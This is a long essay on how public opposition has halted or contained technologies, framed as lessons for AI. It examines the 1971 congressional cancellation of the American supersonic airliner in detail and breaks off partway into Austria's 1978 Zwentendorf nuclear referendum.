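# When public opposition stopped a technology: four historical cases and what they imply for AI

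## How to tell whether the public stopped a technology

Public opposition to a technology is resistance by ordinary people, as voters, protesters, litigants or customers, to something that governments or companies want to build or sell. The technology often goes ahead anyway, but four cases are well-known exceptions. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner that the White House and the aircraft industry wanted. In 1978 Austrians voted, by less than one percentage point, against starting up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors, and it shut the last of them in 2023. Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes breeders have altered in the laboratory, are hardly grown in Europe, although farmers in the Americas plant them widely.

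People who want to slow down artificial intelligence (AI) and people who fear they will succeed can both point to these cases. But a technology that failed amid protest may have failed for other reasons, so the cases can be a guide to AI only if we know how much of each outcome the public caused.

### Halt, reversal and containment

A halt stops a technology before it enters regular use. The American airliner and the Zwentendorf plant were halts, because no airline ever flew the aircraft and the plant never went into operation. A reversal withdraws a technology already in use, as in Germany's exit from nuclear power. Containment keeps a technology out of some places or uses while it spreads elsewhere, as with GM crops in Europe.

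Which label fits depends partly on how large an area one considers. Several of Austria's neighbours went on building reactors, and Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers until 2003. Worldwide, all four outcomes look like containment. Austria's anti-nuclear groups recognised this limit early. Bayer recounts in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that their national federation demanded in 1976 that there be no reactors at the country's borders either.

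A government can usually accept a halt more easily than a reversal, because less money has gone into the project. Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, gives this as a reason why anti-nuclear movements did best in countries that had not yet started to build. Zwentendorf fits this rule badly, because it counts as a halt even though the plant was already finished.

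In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi makes a related distinction between reactive success, where a movement prevents something, and proactive success, where it obtains something new. Reactive success requires only a veto, but proactive success requires a state that is both willing and able to act, which Kriesi thinks is rare anywhere. Halts and containment are mostly reactive. A reversal is closer to proactive success, since legislators have to pass the law that closes the reactors.

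A veto also requires a decision point, which is a single vote, permit, approval or payment without which the technology cannot go ahead. Zwentendorf was a single plant that needed permission to start, and the airliner faced a decision point each time Congress voted on its funding. A technology that thousands of firms can adopt without anyone's permission may have no decision point.

### How opinion reaches a decision

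A poll majority against a technology does not stop it unless someone with authority or money acts on that opposition. The public can stop it most directly by voting, though few countries readily offer such a vote. Kriesi considers the most useful form for protesters to be the popular initiative, which lets citizens put their own question to the electorate. It exists mainly in Switzerland and some American states. Elsewhere, politicians decide whether to hold a vote, as Austria's chancellor did in 1978.

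Public opposition can affect policy indirectly, through politicians' fear of losing an election. In a model that Kolb borrows, every politician has a policy they personally prefer and a policy most likely to get them re-elected. If the two are far apart, voters may replace the politician, or the politician may anticipate this and change position first. The second process leaves little evidence because voters never punish the government at an election. It also depends on what politicians believe the public thinks, so a march or a petition can matter because it informs them, even when it changes nobody's mind.

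Opponents can also press legislators one at a time. This is easier in the United States than in most parliaments because party platforms do not bind candidates for Congress (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010, *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*). A close vote on one budget item then depends on a few legislators whom constituents can telephone.

Consumers can stop a technology without any government action. Even a legal technology can lack a market if shoppers avoid the product, or if supermarkets merely expect them to. Much of the research is little help here because it concerns governments. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* deliberately excludes boycotts of companies, and Haunss (2009), in a review of the book, suggested adding a mechanism of economic pressure to its framework.

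Delay is the slowest way for the public to stop a technology. German opponents of nuclear power sued repeatedly in the 1970s, but their suits permanently stopped only one plant. According to Kolb, the suits suspended construction at several sites and made licensing officials so anxious about the next lawsuit that they checked every conceivable objection in advance. Safety requirements also rose. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changed safety rules. Meanwhile, demand for power grew more slowly than planners had forecast, so some of the delayed plants were no longer needed.

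When public opposition works through elections, its effect depends heavily on salience, which is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. Suppose a government that won its last election by 53 percent to 47 wants to build an unpopular plant. If 70 percent of voters dislike the plant but all of them still vote on taxes and pensions as before, the government loses no votes by building it. If only 30 percent dislike it, but a fifth of these are government supporters who would switch sides over it, the government loses 6 percent of the electorate to its opponents and is defeated by 53 to 47. A poll that measures only support and opposition would make the first case look like the greater threat to the government.

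Those voters can switch only if a large party opposes the project, which is why Kolb expects opinion to affect policy only where salience is high and elites are split. Elites are split when parties, officials, firms or experts openly disagree, and this gives opponents powerful allies. The division can also affect the courts. German judges who suspended work on the Brokdorf reactor in 1977 asked how they were to ascertain the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it.

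Researchers use "political opportunity structure" to mean the features of a political system, such as its openness and its party competition, that help or hinder a protest movement. Meyer (2004) argues in *Protest and Political Opportunities* that the context in which a movement emerges influences its development and potential impact. Kriesi judges how open a country is by asking whether regions have real power or only the capital does, whether parliament and the courts can overrule the executive, whether the civil service acts as one body, and whether citizens can force a vote. By these criteria, Switzerland is very open and France is closed. But a state in which many bodies can block a decision also has difficulty carrying out anything a movement wants done.

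Kolb avoids the term because he thinks scholars have stretched it to cover every aspect of a movement's surroundings. He also counts elite division separately from the fixed institutions. This separation is useful in practice because a split between two parties can open or close within months, while a federal constitution will still be there in ten years.

### Five places to look for an effect

Protest can change one stage of a decision without changing the others, so "Did the protest work?" is too coarse a question. *社会運動は政治を変えるのか* (重冨, 2015), a Japanese survey of the field, lists Kolb's five kinds of impact as effects on the agenda, the alternatives under discussion, policy, implementation, and the results of policy in society at large.

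In a hypothetical case, a government plans to license delivery drones across the country by a routine order, and people who live under the planned routes object to the noise. If parliament then holds a debate it had not planned, the protest has had an impact on the agenda. If a committee drafts a second plan alongside the ministry's, with no night flights over towns, the impact is on the alternatives. If parliament adopts the second plan, the impact is on policy. The impact on implementation depends on the aviation office, which may withdraw permits from firms that fly at night, or may have two inspectors for the whole country and catch nobody. The last kind of impact is on life in the towns. The residents wanted quiet nights, and even a well-enforced ban will not give them that if the firms send vans instead.

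Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into agenda, content, passage and implementation, and report that protest has the most influence on the agenda. This is discouraging for people trying to stop a technology, because debate alone does not stop it. But opponents, unlike reformers, do not have to win at every stage. The German lawsuits, for example, left official policy in place and affected almost only its implementation.

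### The problem of cause

What matters is opposition's counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the obvious substitutes, such as how widely a technology is used, can mislead badly. Kolb judges the Swiss movement against nuclear power to have been far more successful than the Canadian one, because Switzerland had planned much more nuclear power than it built. Yet when Kolb wrote, nuclear plants supplied 37 percent of Switzerland's electricity and 12 percent of Canada's.

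Comparing plans with results is better, but the result depends on which plan one picks. Earlier researchers used a 1973 forecast, which was too low for some countries because many governments enlarged their nuclear programmes after that year's oil crisis. Later forecasts already allowed for the protests. Kolb instead used each country's records to calculate the share of planned reactors that never ran or that the authorities ended early. Even this share overstates the opposition's effect where a reactor would have been abandoned anyway for lack of money or demand.

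The most common rival explanation is that the technology failed for financial reasons. A project that is over budget and short of buyers may be close to cancellation before any protest begins, and a government may prefer to credit the public with a decision it had already made on financial grounds. Some scholars have argued that poor economics, more than protest, ended the American reactor orders. Kolb accepts that costs persuaded the utilities but replies that protest had helped to raise those costs. If Kolb is right, money and public opposition are not separate explanations, and it is more useful to ask which costs would have arisen without the protest.

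Politicians can also influence public opinion, because people take cues from the parties they trust. A split among leaders may produce the public hostility that seems to have caused the split. Kolb finds that divisions among leaders and hostile opinion were closely correlated in the nuclear case, and suspects that this is not a coincidence. Bayer argues that the parties and the big interest associations contributed more than the movement or the population to Austria's later rejection of nuclear power, which Austrians now regard as part of their national character. A survey taken years after a decision may therefore reflect the decision's effect on public opinion.

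Researchers disagree about how much influence the public has once all this is allowed for. Amenta and colleagues describe one camp that credits movements with most important political change and another that finds them rarely influential, and they think the evidence has not settled the matter. Part of the difficulty is that the dispute concerns organised movements, which are different from public opinion. A few thousand determined people can block a building site while the majority supports the project or does not care. On the sceptical side, *Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) tracked the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995 and found little or no effect on policy, except where mobilisation coincided with political allies and favourable opinion. The study measured policy through government spending, which could easily miss a single refused permit. Its main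 finding still bears on the four cases, because it suggests that protest is one of several causes and has little effect alone.

### Why four successes are not enough

The airliner, Zwentendorf, Germany and GM crops are on the list because the technology was stopped, which limits what they can teach us. All four might have involved large protests and a divided elite, for example, but those conditions would not explain the outcome if they were equally present in countries where the technology went ahead. Successes alone can show only that a condition is unnecessary, if opposition succeeded without it in at least one case.

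Kolb complains that research on movements has this fault throughout. Comparisons of anti-nuclear protest repeatedly use France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where the movements were large and visible. This leaves out weak movements that failed and some of the most complete victories. Opponents in Ireland and Norway prevented the first reactor, but few comparative researchers took an interest. Comparisons therefore have to include failures, and quiet successes where they can be found. Kolb compared 18 countries this way and found no reliable connection between a movement's strength and its results, which a study of victories alone could not have shown.

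There are more plausible causes than cases, even when we include cases where opposition failed, so we can't tell which causes mattered by counting cases. The remaining evidence has to come from the details of each case: who had the power to decide, what they intended before the opposition grew, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether similar projects without opponents ended the same way.

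## The American supersonic airliner, cancelled in 1971

The American supersonic airliner, known at the time as the supersonic transport or SST, is easier to study than most cases because the votes on its funding show when opinion in each chamber of Congress shifted and by how much. No accident or scandal prompted Congress to refuse the money in March 1971. Opponents had spent several years arguing about noise, public money and the upper atmosphere.

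### Why a sonic boom reaches everyone under the route

A flying aircraft creates pressure changes in the air that spread at the speed of sound, so people can hear a slower aircraft coming. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns these pressure changes, and they pile up into shock waves. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal from the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the shock waves merge into two as they travel, one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear a noise that sounds like a crack or a clap of thunder.

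An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes the speed of sound. Its shock waves form a cone that trails behind it. The sine of the angle between the cone's surface and the flight path is 1/M, where M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At Mach 2.7, the planned speed of the final American design, the angle is about 22 degrees. If we ignore how temperature bends the waves, the boom from an aircraft at 65,000 feet reaches a point on the ground when the aircraft is about 30 miles past that point.

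The cone sweeps across the country like the wake of a boat, and everyone within its width hears a boom. William Shurcliff, a physicist who led the campaign against the aircraft, put that width at 50 miles. At that width, the boom from a 2,000-mile flight would cover 100,000 square miles, roughly the area of Colorado. Ordinary aircraft noise mostly bothers people who live near airports, but the boom would also have reached farms and small towns that the airliner would not have served. The residents of those places were also represented in Congress.

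Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot. The planners expected the airliner to produce up to 1.5 pounds while cruising and 2.0 while accelerating. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but the pressure rises so abruptly that it rattles windows and startles people.

### A government aircraft

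In November 1962 Britain and France announced that they would build Concorde together. Three days later the head of the FAA, Najeeb Halaby, warned President Kennedy that without a rival aircraft the United States would lose 50,000 jobs and $4 billion in income. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, distrusted these forecasts. But in the spring of 1963 Pan Am, then the leading American international airline, took options on six Concordes, and on 5 June Kennedy announced a national programme to build a supersonic airliner.

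Kennedy proposed that the government pay up to 75 percent of the development cost and the manufacturers the rest. The manufacturers thought their share was too large. Under the 1967 contracts, the government paid 90 percent of the planned cost of the prototypes, which it hoped to recover through royalties on later sales. Boeing therefore could not continue without funding from Congress, which most AI developers do not depend on.

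Boeing, Lockheed and North American submitted designs in January 1964. The FAA soon dropped North American's, and after almost three years it chose Boeing's over Lockheed's. The Boeing 2707 was to carry up to 300 passengers, with pivoting wings that spread out for landing and folded back for fast flight. The reviewers thought Lockheed's fixed-wing aircraft was simpler and less risky, but slightly noisier and inferior in performance. Boeing gave up the pivoting wing in October 1968 because it was too heavy, cut the aircraft to 234 seats, and began work on two prototypes in September 1969, two years behind schedule.

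### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

The FAA had meanwhile tried to find out whether people would tolerate sonic booms. From 3 February to 30 July 1964, military jets flew over Oklahoma City faster than sound, normally eight times a day. The city was a favourable place for the test, since almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection with aviation and the Chamber of Commerce had held a dinner to celebrate the city's selection.

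Paul Borsky of the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran the survey. His report, *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, counted 1,253 booms. Interviewers questioned 2,852 adults three times each, after 11, 19 and 25 weeks, and presented the interviews as a general survey about life in the area. They asked whether residents could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. More than 90 percent said they could in the first round, 81 percent in the second and 73 percent in the third, when about a quarter said they could not. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 44 and then 56 percent.

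The FAA made the booms stronger as the months passed, so the effects of loudness and time are hard to separate. The typical boom under the flight path measured 1.13 pounds per square foot in the first period and 1.60 in the last. Borsky thought loudness explained most of the change. But John Dunning, an engineering dean at Columbia University, and Gordon Bain, the FAA official in charge of the airliner, pointed out in a commentary that reactions had not improved when the pilots made the booms weaker for part of July. If annoyance grew mainly with exposure, six months of tests would understate how annoyed people would be after years of airline service. The last period is also the best guide to the airliner, because the earlier booms were mostly weaker than the planners expected the airliner's to be. The tests included no night flights.

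Borsky's choice of respondents pushed the results the other way. About 29 percent of residents thought it improper to complain even when annoyed, and Borsky excluded them from the main findings because they might be hiding their feelings. That left 2,033 people. Even if everyone excluded could have lived with the booms, the share of the whole sample who could not would still be nearly a fifth.

FAA officials could have concluded that a large majority accepted the noise, but Dunning and Bain asked how large a majority the government would need before it could call a boom acceptable. If ten million people lived under the routes and a quarter of them felt that they could not live with the noise, that would be 2.5 million people.

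Complaints understated how many people were annoyed. Only one annoyed person in twelve contacted the FAA's complaint office, and 70 percent of respondents did not know where to complain. People's views of the aircraft also affected their tolerance of the noise. In the last round, the booms were acceptable to 92 percent of those who thought the airliner essential, the local booms necessary and the damage imaginary, but to only 57 percent of those with the opposite views. Campaigners who persuaded people that the country did not need the aircraft could therefore also expect them to tolerate the noise less.

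More than 40 percent of residents believed that the booms had damaged their homes. The FAA's instrumented test houses showed no significant damage, though engineers thought the vibration had worsened small paint cracks in two of them. Residents filed 4,530 damage claims, according to the FAA commentary, and the agency rejected most of them. Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator who had supported the airliner, withdrew his support after receiving hundreds of letters about how the agency had treated the claimants.

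Time's *Boom Town*, published during the flights, described them as a six-month test, and they lasted three or four days short of six months. If public anger ended the tests early, as accounts often say, it was only by those few days. Residents won a restraining order in May, but it stopped the flights only briefly.

Oklahoma City residents were not unusually quick to object to sonic booms. Gizmodo reports 1,624 damage claims after 150 flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, or about 11 per flight, compared with fewer than four per boom in Oklahoma City. St. Louis was much larger, which may explain the difference. In Chicago, 49 flights in 1965 led to 7,116 formal complaints.

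### The campaign and its allies

Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran the small organisation largely by post from Cambridge, Massachusetts. The League bought newspaper advertisements and supplied journalists and legislators with figures. In 1970 Shurcliff published a paperback, the *SST and Sonic Boom Handbook*. By then environmental concerns had become much more prominent in American politics, and millions of people took part in the first Earth Day that April. The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and other groups joined a national coalition against the aircraft, and they had members in far more congressional districts than the League did.

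Some of the most effective opponents cared more about money than noise. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, regarded the airliner as wasteful spending and had fought it for ten years, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. Economists including Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, who disagreed about much else in economic policy, also objected. Friedman argued that if the aircraft was worth building, Boeing would find it profitable to build without a subsidy.

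The administration was also divided. Early in 1969 President Nixon asked a committee from several departments to review the project, and most of the comments were unfavourable. A separate panel of scientists under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding it. Nixon decided in September 1969 to go ahead anyway. Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin congressman, then got the departmental reviews released, which allowed opponents to quote the government's own officials. The White House kept Garwin's report secret until after the 1971 votes, but Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft in 1970.

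The division among elites crossed party lines. The Republican White House had the support of the trade unions and the two Democratic senators from Washington state, where Boeing built its aircraft. Republicans who disliked the spending could vote with Proxmire. Legislators in both parties could therefore find respectable allies whichever way they voted.

### The votes

The House narrowly approved the year's funding for the airliner in May 1970, but the Senate voted 52 to 41 on 3 December to remove it. Because both chambers must pass the same text, negotiators from each met to settle the difference, and they kept the funding. The Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023) records that the House accepted the negotiators' version on 15 December and that the Senate killed it on 29 December.

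Congress had to compromise because the same bill funded the rest of the Department of Transportation. It agreed to fund the airliner until the end of March 1971, and each chamber would then hold a vote on the airliner alone. Until then, members could tell constituents that they had supported a transport budget that happened to include the aircraft.

On 18 March the House voted 218 to 204 against further money, then confirmed the decision by 215 to 204 on a roll call, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. The aircraft would have survived the roll call if six members had switched sides. In the Senate, supporters tried to restore $134 million for the two prototypes, a figure given in the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard *SST* (1971). They lost by 51 to 46 on 24 March, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*, and would have won if three senators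 had switched sides.

Nixon worked hard for those votes. In the days before the roll call, he wrote to Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to announce that a naval shipyard on her state's border had been saved. Smith showed the letter to reporters and voted no. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who had backed the plane before, also voted no and said that his constituents' mail had run heavily against it this time. His explanation is the most direct evidence that public opinion changed a vote, though friends told Time that his wife had become concerned about ecological hazards.

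Overall, however, the opponents' share of the Senate vote fell from 56 percent in December to 53 percent in March. Time reported that the 11 new senators elected in November 1970 opposed the aircraft by the same margin as the 11 they replaced. The decisive change came in the House, which had protected the project until then.

A change in how the House voted may be part of the reason. Until 1971, it decided most amendments without recording how each member voted. A reform that took effect that year let members demand a recorded vote, and the airliner became one of the first important tests. Members who had quietly supported the aircraft in 1970 now had to do so publicly, while environmental groups were watching. But the reform alone does not easily explain the result, because the House reversed itself two months later, when its votes were just as public.

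In May supporters tried to redirect $85.3 million from closing down the programme to continuing it, and the House narrowly agreed. The Senate ended the project on 19 May by voting 58 to 37 to remove the continuation money, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. It then voted 92 to 3 for termination payments to the manufacturers and to airlines that had invested, according to Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), a New Zealand newspaper report.

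### When the ozone argument came

People sometimes say that fear for the ozone layer stopped the aircraft. Ozone is a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In May 1970 Russell Train, Nixon's own environmental adviser, warned Congress that 500 supersonic airliners might, over some years, increase the water in the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent. The added water could warm the ground and hamper ozone formation. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, testified that a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. Supporters of the aircraft mocked his interest in flying saucers.

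The stronger version of the argument concerned nitrogen oxides in the engine exhaust, which destroy ozone without being used up. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated the size of the effect in the spring of 1971 and published it in *Science* in August, after the decisive votes. Later estimates were much lower, and a 1995 analysis put the ozone loss from a fleet of 500 aircraft at 1 to 2 percent.

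The ozone argument therefore cannot have been the main reason for the Senate's vote in December 1970, when opponents had only the tentative version about water vapour. But it did help them answer the obvious reply to complaints about the sonic boom, which was that the government could confine supersonic flight to the oceans. That restriction would not protect the ozone layer, because flights over the ocean could also damage it.

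After one of the House votes in the aircraft's favour, Nixon responded to these worries in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* by repeating a pledge not to begin production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". Supporters could then say that Congress was deciding only whether to build and test two prototypes. The pledge reassured too few senators, but because of it, a victory for Nixon would not have guaranteed a fleet.

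### Whether poor economics would have ended it anyway

The airlines had doubts from the beginning. Their international association published requirements for supersonic airliners that were practically impossible to meet, and people in the industry understood them as a warning. A supersonic aircraft burns far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and it can recover the extra cost only by making many more trips. The FAA had forecast a market for 500 aircraft. By October 1969 Boeing had reservations for 122 from 26 airlines, none of which were obliged to buy.

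After Congress refused to fund the aircraft, Boeing did not offer to finance it. During the attempted revival, Boeing's chairman, William Allen, said restarting would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, several times the sum the House had just approved. This probably helps explain why the Senate's margin against the aircraft grew from 5 votes in March to 21 in May. But the cost was partly due to the March votes, which had led Boeing to begin breaking up its teams. The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington state history.

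Concorde's record also supports the economic explanation. Its builders expected to sell 150, but only 14 entered commercial service, with heavy government subsidies. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the oil crisis late that year made fuel several times more expensive. The American aircraft would have been larger and faster than Concorde, and it had not yet flown when it was cancelled.

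But Concorde also shows that governments sometimes build an airliner that makes no commercial sense, and Nixon wanted to do so in 1971. The economic objections were nearly as old as the programme, and Congress had funded it every year regardless, so they cannot by themselves explain why it stopped when it did. In 1970 and 1971 the programme faced a new combination of an environmental movement with members across the country, official doubts that had become public, and a separate vote on the aircraft. Delays and rising costs also counted against it.

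The two explanations also overlap. An airliner allowed to fly supersonically only over water has fewer routes, and so fewer buyers. Public hostility to sonic booms made such a restriction likely well before the government imposed one, and airlines had to plan for it. The opposition therefore caused some of the poor economics, just as Kolb argues that it caused some of the cost of nuclear power.

The votes were so close that Congress would probably have kept funding the prototypes in 1971 if there had been no organised opposition. It is much less likely that hundreds of the aircraft would have entered service. Most likely, two expensive prototypes would have been built, and the programme would then have been cancelled after the oil crisis or produced a small subsidised fleet like Concorde's. If so, the opposition had a large effect on the 1971 decision but only a modest one on the long-term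 future of supersonic travel.

### Concorde and the ban on overland flight

Concorde had organised opponents too. Richard Wiggs, a British teacher, founded the Anti-Concorde Project in the 1960s, exchanged information with Shurcliff, and paid for newspaper advertisements with readers' donations. The British campaigners made many of the same arguments as the Americans, and the British government had its own doubts about the cost. But Britain had signed a treaty with France that had no provision for withdrawal. When a new government considered cancelling in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages. Parliament had no vote like the one in Congress in March 1971, when a few legislators could end the American project without causing a dispute with another country. Concorde entered service in 1976.

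In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The agency now attributes the prohibition to the "significant public backlash" during its tests of the 1960s and 1970s. At the time, it explained that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. With the Boeing project cancelled, the prohibition mainly hurt foreign manufacturers, which made it easier for the American government to adopt. A 1978 rule also barred aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing booms in the United States, even while they were over the sea.

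The ban on supersonic flight over land outlasted Concorde and may have mattered more in the long run than the cancellation. Congress had refused to fund one aircraft, but a later company could have built another with its own money. The ban closed overland routes to any successor. It contained the technology without ending it, since supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, which told the FAA to repeal the ban. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency missed it and signed a proposal on 30 June 2026. Congress had also pressed for the change, according to *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026). The House had passed a repeal bill by voice vote in March, and a Senate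 committee approved a similar one in July.

The FAA proposes to replace the limit on speed with a limit on noise. Operators could fly faster than sound if the overpressure on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the typical level under the flight path in Oklahoma City in the last weeks of the tests. One way to meet this limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound at high altitude. The air is warmer lower down, so sound travels faster there, and under the right conditions the shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

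An aircraft like the Boeing 2707, whose booms would be more than ten times the proposed limit, would still be illegal over land at its cruising speed. The proposal would therefore end the ban but keep most of the protection that the ban's supporters wanted in 1973. It excludes even the softer "thump" that NASA hopes to achieve with its experimental X-59, pending more research on such designs.

The FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations before drafting the proposal. The public then had until 17 August 2026 to comment, and the old ban stays in force until the agency adopts a final rule. It still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and the executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

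## Austria's vote against a finished nuclear plant, 1978

The nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, was ready to run. Its fuel had arrived, and its owners stood to lose far more by abandoning it than by switching it on. Financial trouble therefore explains much less of the outcome than it does for the American airliner, which was years away from carrying passengers when Congress stopped it and would probably have lost money. Besides public opposition, the main possible explanation for the Austrian outcome is party politics.

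### A plant that everyone in power wanted

The conservative People's Party (ÖVP) and the Socialist Party (SPÖ) dominated Austrian politics in the 1960s and 1970s. Together they won about nine votes in ten and settled economic policy with the trade unions and the employers' associations. Both parties, the unions and the employers wanted nuclear power. The electricity companies were less keen at first, Bayer notes, because Austria had no uranium deposits and could still build cheap hydroelectric dams.

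The industry decided in 1967 to build a plant, and Andreas Maurer, the ÖVP governor of Lower Austria, secured it for his state. The Geological Survey had advised against the area in 1962, according to *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (Martinovsky, 2012). Martinovsky takes this from Alexander Tollmann, a geologist who became one of the plant's best-known opponents.

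The national electricity company owned half of the project, and the utilities of seven states owned the rest. After seeing a new cost estimate early in 1971, the national company asked for a two-year delay. It wanted to build a dam on the Danube first, which would produce cheaper and more reliable power. Industry and Lower Austria's politicians protested, and the owners voted in March 1971 to go ahead. The owners broke ground on 4 April 1972, according to the plant's website, NPP Zwentendorf, though Martinovsky dates the start of construction a year earlier.

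Few people in the region objected to the plant in the early 1970s. More than half of residents favoured it, and more than 30 percent did not care either way. The SPÖ under Bruno Kreisky, chancellor since 1970, took over the project from an ÖVP government and made it part of a larger programme. By 1976 the party's energy plan included three nuclear plants by 1990, according to Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), a civic education text.

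### From local protests to a national movement

The first opponents were mostly conservatives and nature lovers who considered themselves unpolitical. About 200 of them travelled to Zwentendorf in 1970 to protest. At a planning hearing in 1972, the campaigner Walther Soyka tried to speak for some 900 people who had authorised him in writing, and the police removed him from the room.

Larger protests began over other plants. Switzerland planned a reactor at Rüthi, a few kilometres from Feldkirch in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state. The *Vorarlberger Nachrichten*, the state's leading newspaper, backed the opponents, and about 20,000 people joined the biggest demonstration. The Austrian government felt obliged to oppose the Swiss reactor while building its own.

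Opponents in Upper Austria collected about 75,000 signatures in 1974 against a second Austrian plant, planned for St. Pantaleon. When Kreisky came to Linz to discuss it in April 1975, most of the audience of 3,500 was hostile. The government postponed the plant and later dropped it. This success came before the one at Zwentendorf and was more typical, because nobody had yet spent much on construction.

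St. Pantaleon also drew in the radical left. After protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany in 1975, more left-wing activists put aside their distrust of the conservationists. Groups from five states met in May 1976 and issued their first common declaration as the Initiative of Austrian Nuclear Plant Opponents (IÖAG, from its German name). Its members agreed on little besides their opposition to nuclear power, but Bayer thinks that having the government, unions and employers united against them helped hold them together.

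### An information campaign that helped the other side

Before the 1975 election, Kreisky had promised a public discussion of nuclear power, and the government began one in October 1976. Officials assumed that people who feared the technology knew too little about it. They divided the subject into ten topics and appointed a moderator for each to recruit qualified scientists from both sides. They asked a sceptic, the environmental scientist Bernd Lötsch, to draw up the list of questions. The scientists would then debate publicly in the state capitals.

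The sociologist Helga Nowotny studied the campaign on the government's behalf, and Martinovsky reproduces her comparison of what was planned with what happened. The organisers had expected undecided citizens who would first learn and then discuss. Organised opponents filled the halls, said they were already well enough informed, and demanded more time for the audience and less for the experts. At almost every event they read out a resolution against the plant and had the audience vote on it. In Linz they occupied the stage, and the organisers gave up for the evening. In Vienna in January 1977, 1,200 people forced their way in, voted out the chairman and turned the discussion to how to prevent Zwentendorf.

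The government had left politicians and the power companies out of the speakers to keep information separate from politics, but this made matters worse. The audience concluded that the scientists were there as cover for a decision the government had already taken. This was hard to deny with the plant nearly finished, and Nowotny thought the bad timing had damaged the campaign's credibility from the start.

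Only about 8,000 people attended, but newspapers across the country reported the banners and the uproar. According to Nowotny, most of the coverage was unfriendly to the protesters and paid little attention to what the experts said. In polls, the share of Austrians who thought nuclear plants were more dangerous than other power stations nevertheless rose from 55 percent in May 1975 to 64 percent after the campaign. Tollmann blamed the campaign for the rise, but more than two years had passed between the polls, and the IÖAG had also been active during that time.

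The campaign's effect on the movement itself is clearer. It gave scattered local groups dates and places to meet, at public expense. The IÖAG planned its events around the government's schedule, with rallies on the eve of the first debate and a national day of action in March 1977 that drew about 4,500 people. In June about 8,000 people gathered at Zwentendorf.

### Why Kreisky let the voters decide

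Demonstrations on this scale could not stop the plant. The SPÖ had a three-seat majority in parliament, and under existing law the plant needed only official permits, nearly all of which it had. Bayer argues that the Austrian political system was closed to outsiders at the time because the two big parties and the economic associations controlled every usual route to a decision.

The opponents got their chance because the SPÖ and the ÖVP failed to agree on the plant. The government had at first said it would start the plant only if all three parties in parliament agreed, but later required only the ÖVP's agreement. Much of the ÖVP, especially its business wing, wanted the plant. But Josef Taus, the party's leader, announced in July 1977 that he was no longer willing to reach an agreement with the SPÖ. In 1978 he united his party behind the position that nuclear power was acceptable in principle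 but that the government had not solved the safety problems. Bayer thinks Taus had Sweden in mind, where the non-socialist parties had come to power in 1976 after making nuclear power an election issue. The small Freedom Party (FPÖ) rejected nuclear power outright.

Kreisky could have used his majority to approve the plant, as Anton Benya, the head of the trade union federation, wanted. But an election was due in 1979, and the SPÖ would then have had to answer alone for a plant that an ÖVP government had begun. Some of its own deputies might also have refused to vote for it.

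The SPÖ's youth organisation proposed a referendum in January 1978. Kreisky rejected the idea, but by June he had changed his mind. Heinz Fischer, who led the SPÖ's deputies, later recalled objecting that Austria could hold a referendum only on a law that parliament had passed, and that Zwentendorf required no law. By Fischer's account, Kreisky answered that parliament could surely invent one. Polls showed about 60 percent of voters in favour of the plant, so Kreisky expected to win and to force the ÖVP to accept the result.

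The SPÖ wrote a law whose first section prohibited any nuclear plant from starting up without parliament's permission and whose second section gave Zwentendorf that permission. The party created this requirement for parliamentary approval, which had not existed before, to get itself out of a political difficulty. All three parties voted to hold the referendum, although only the SPÖ supported the law itself.

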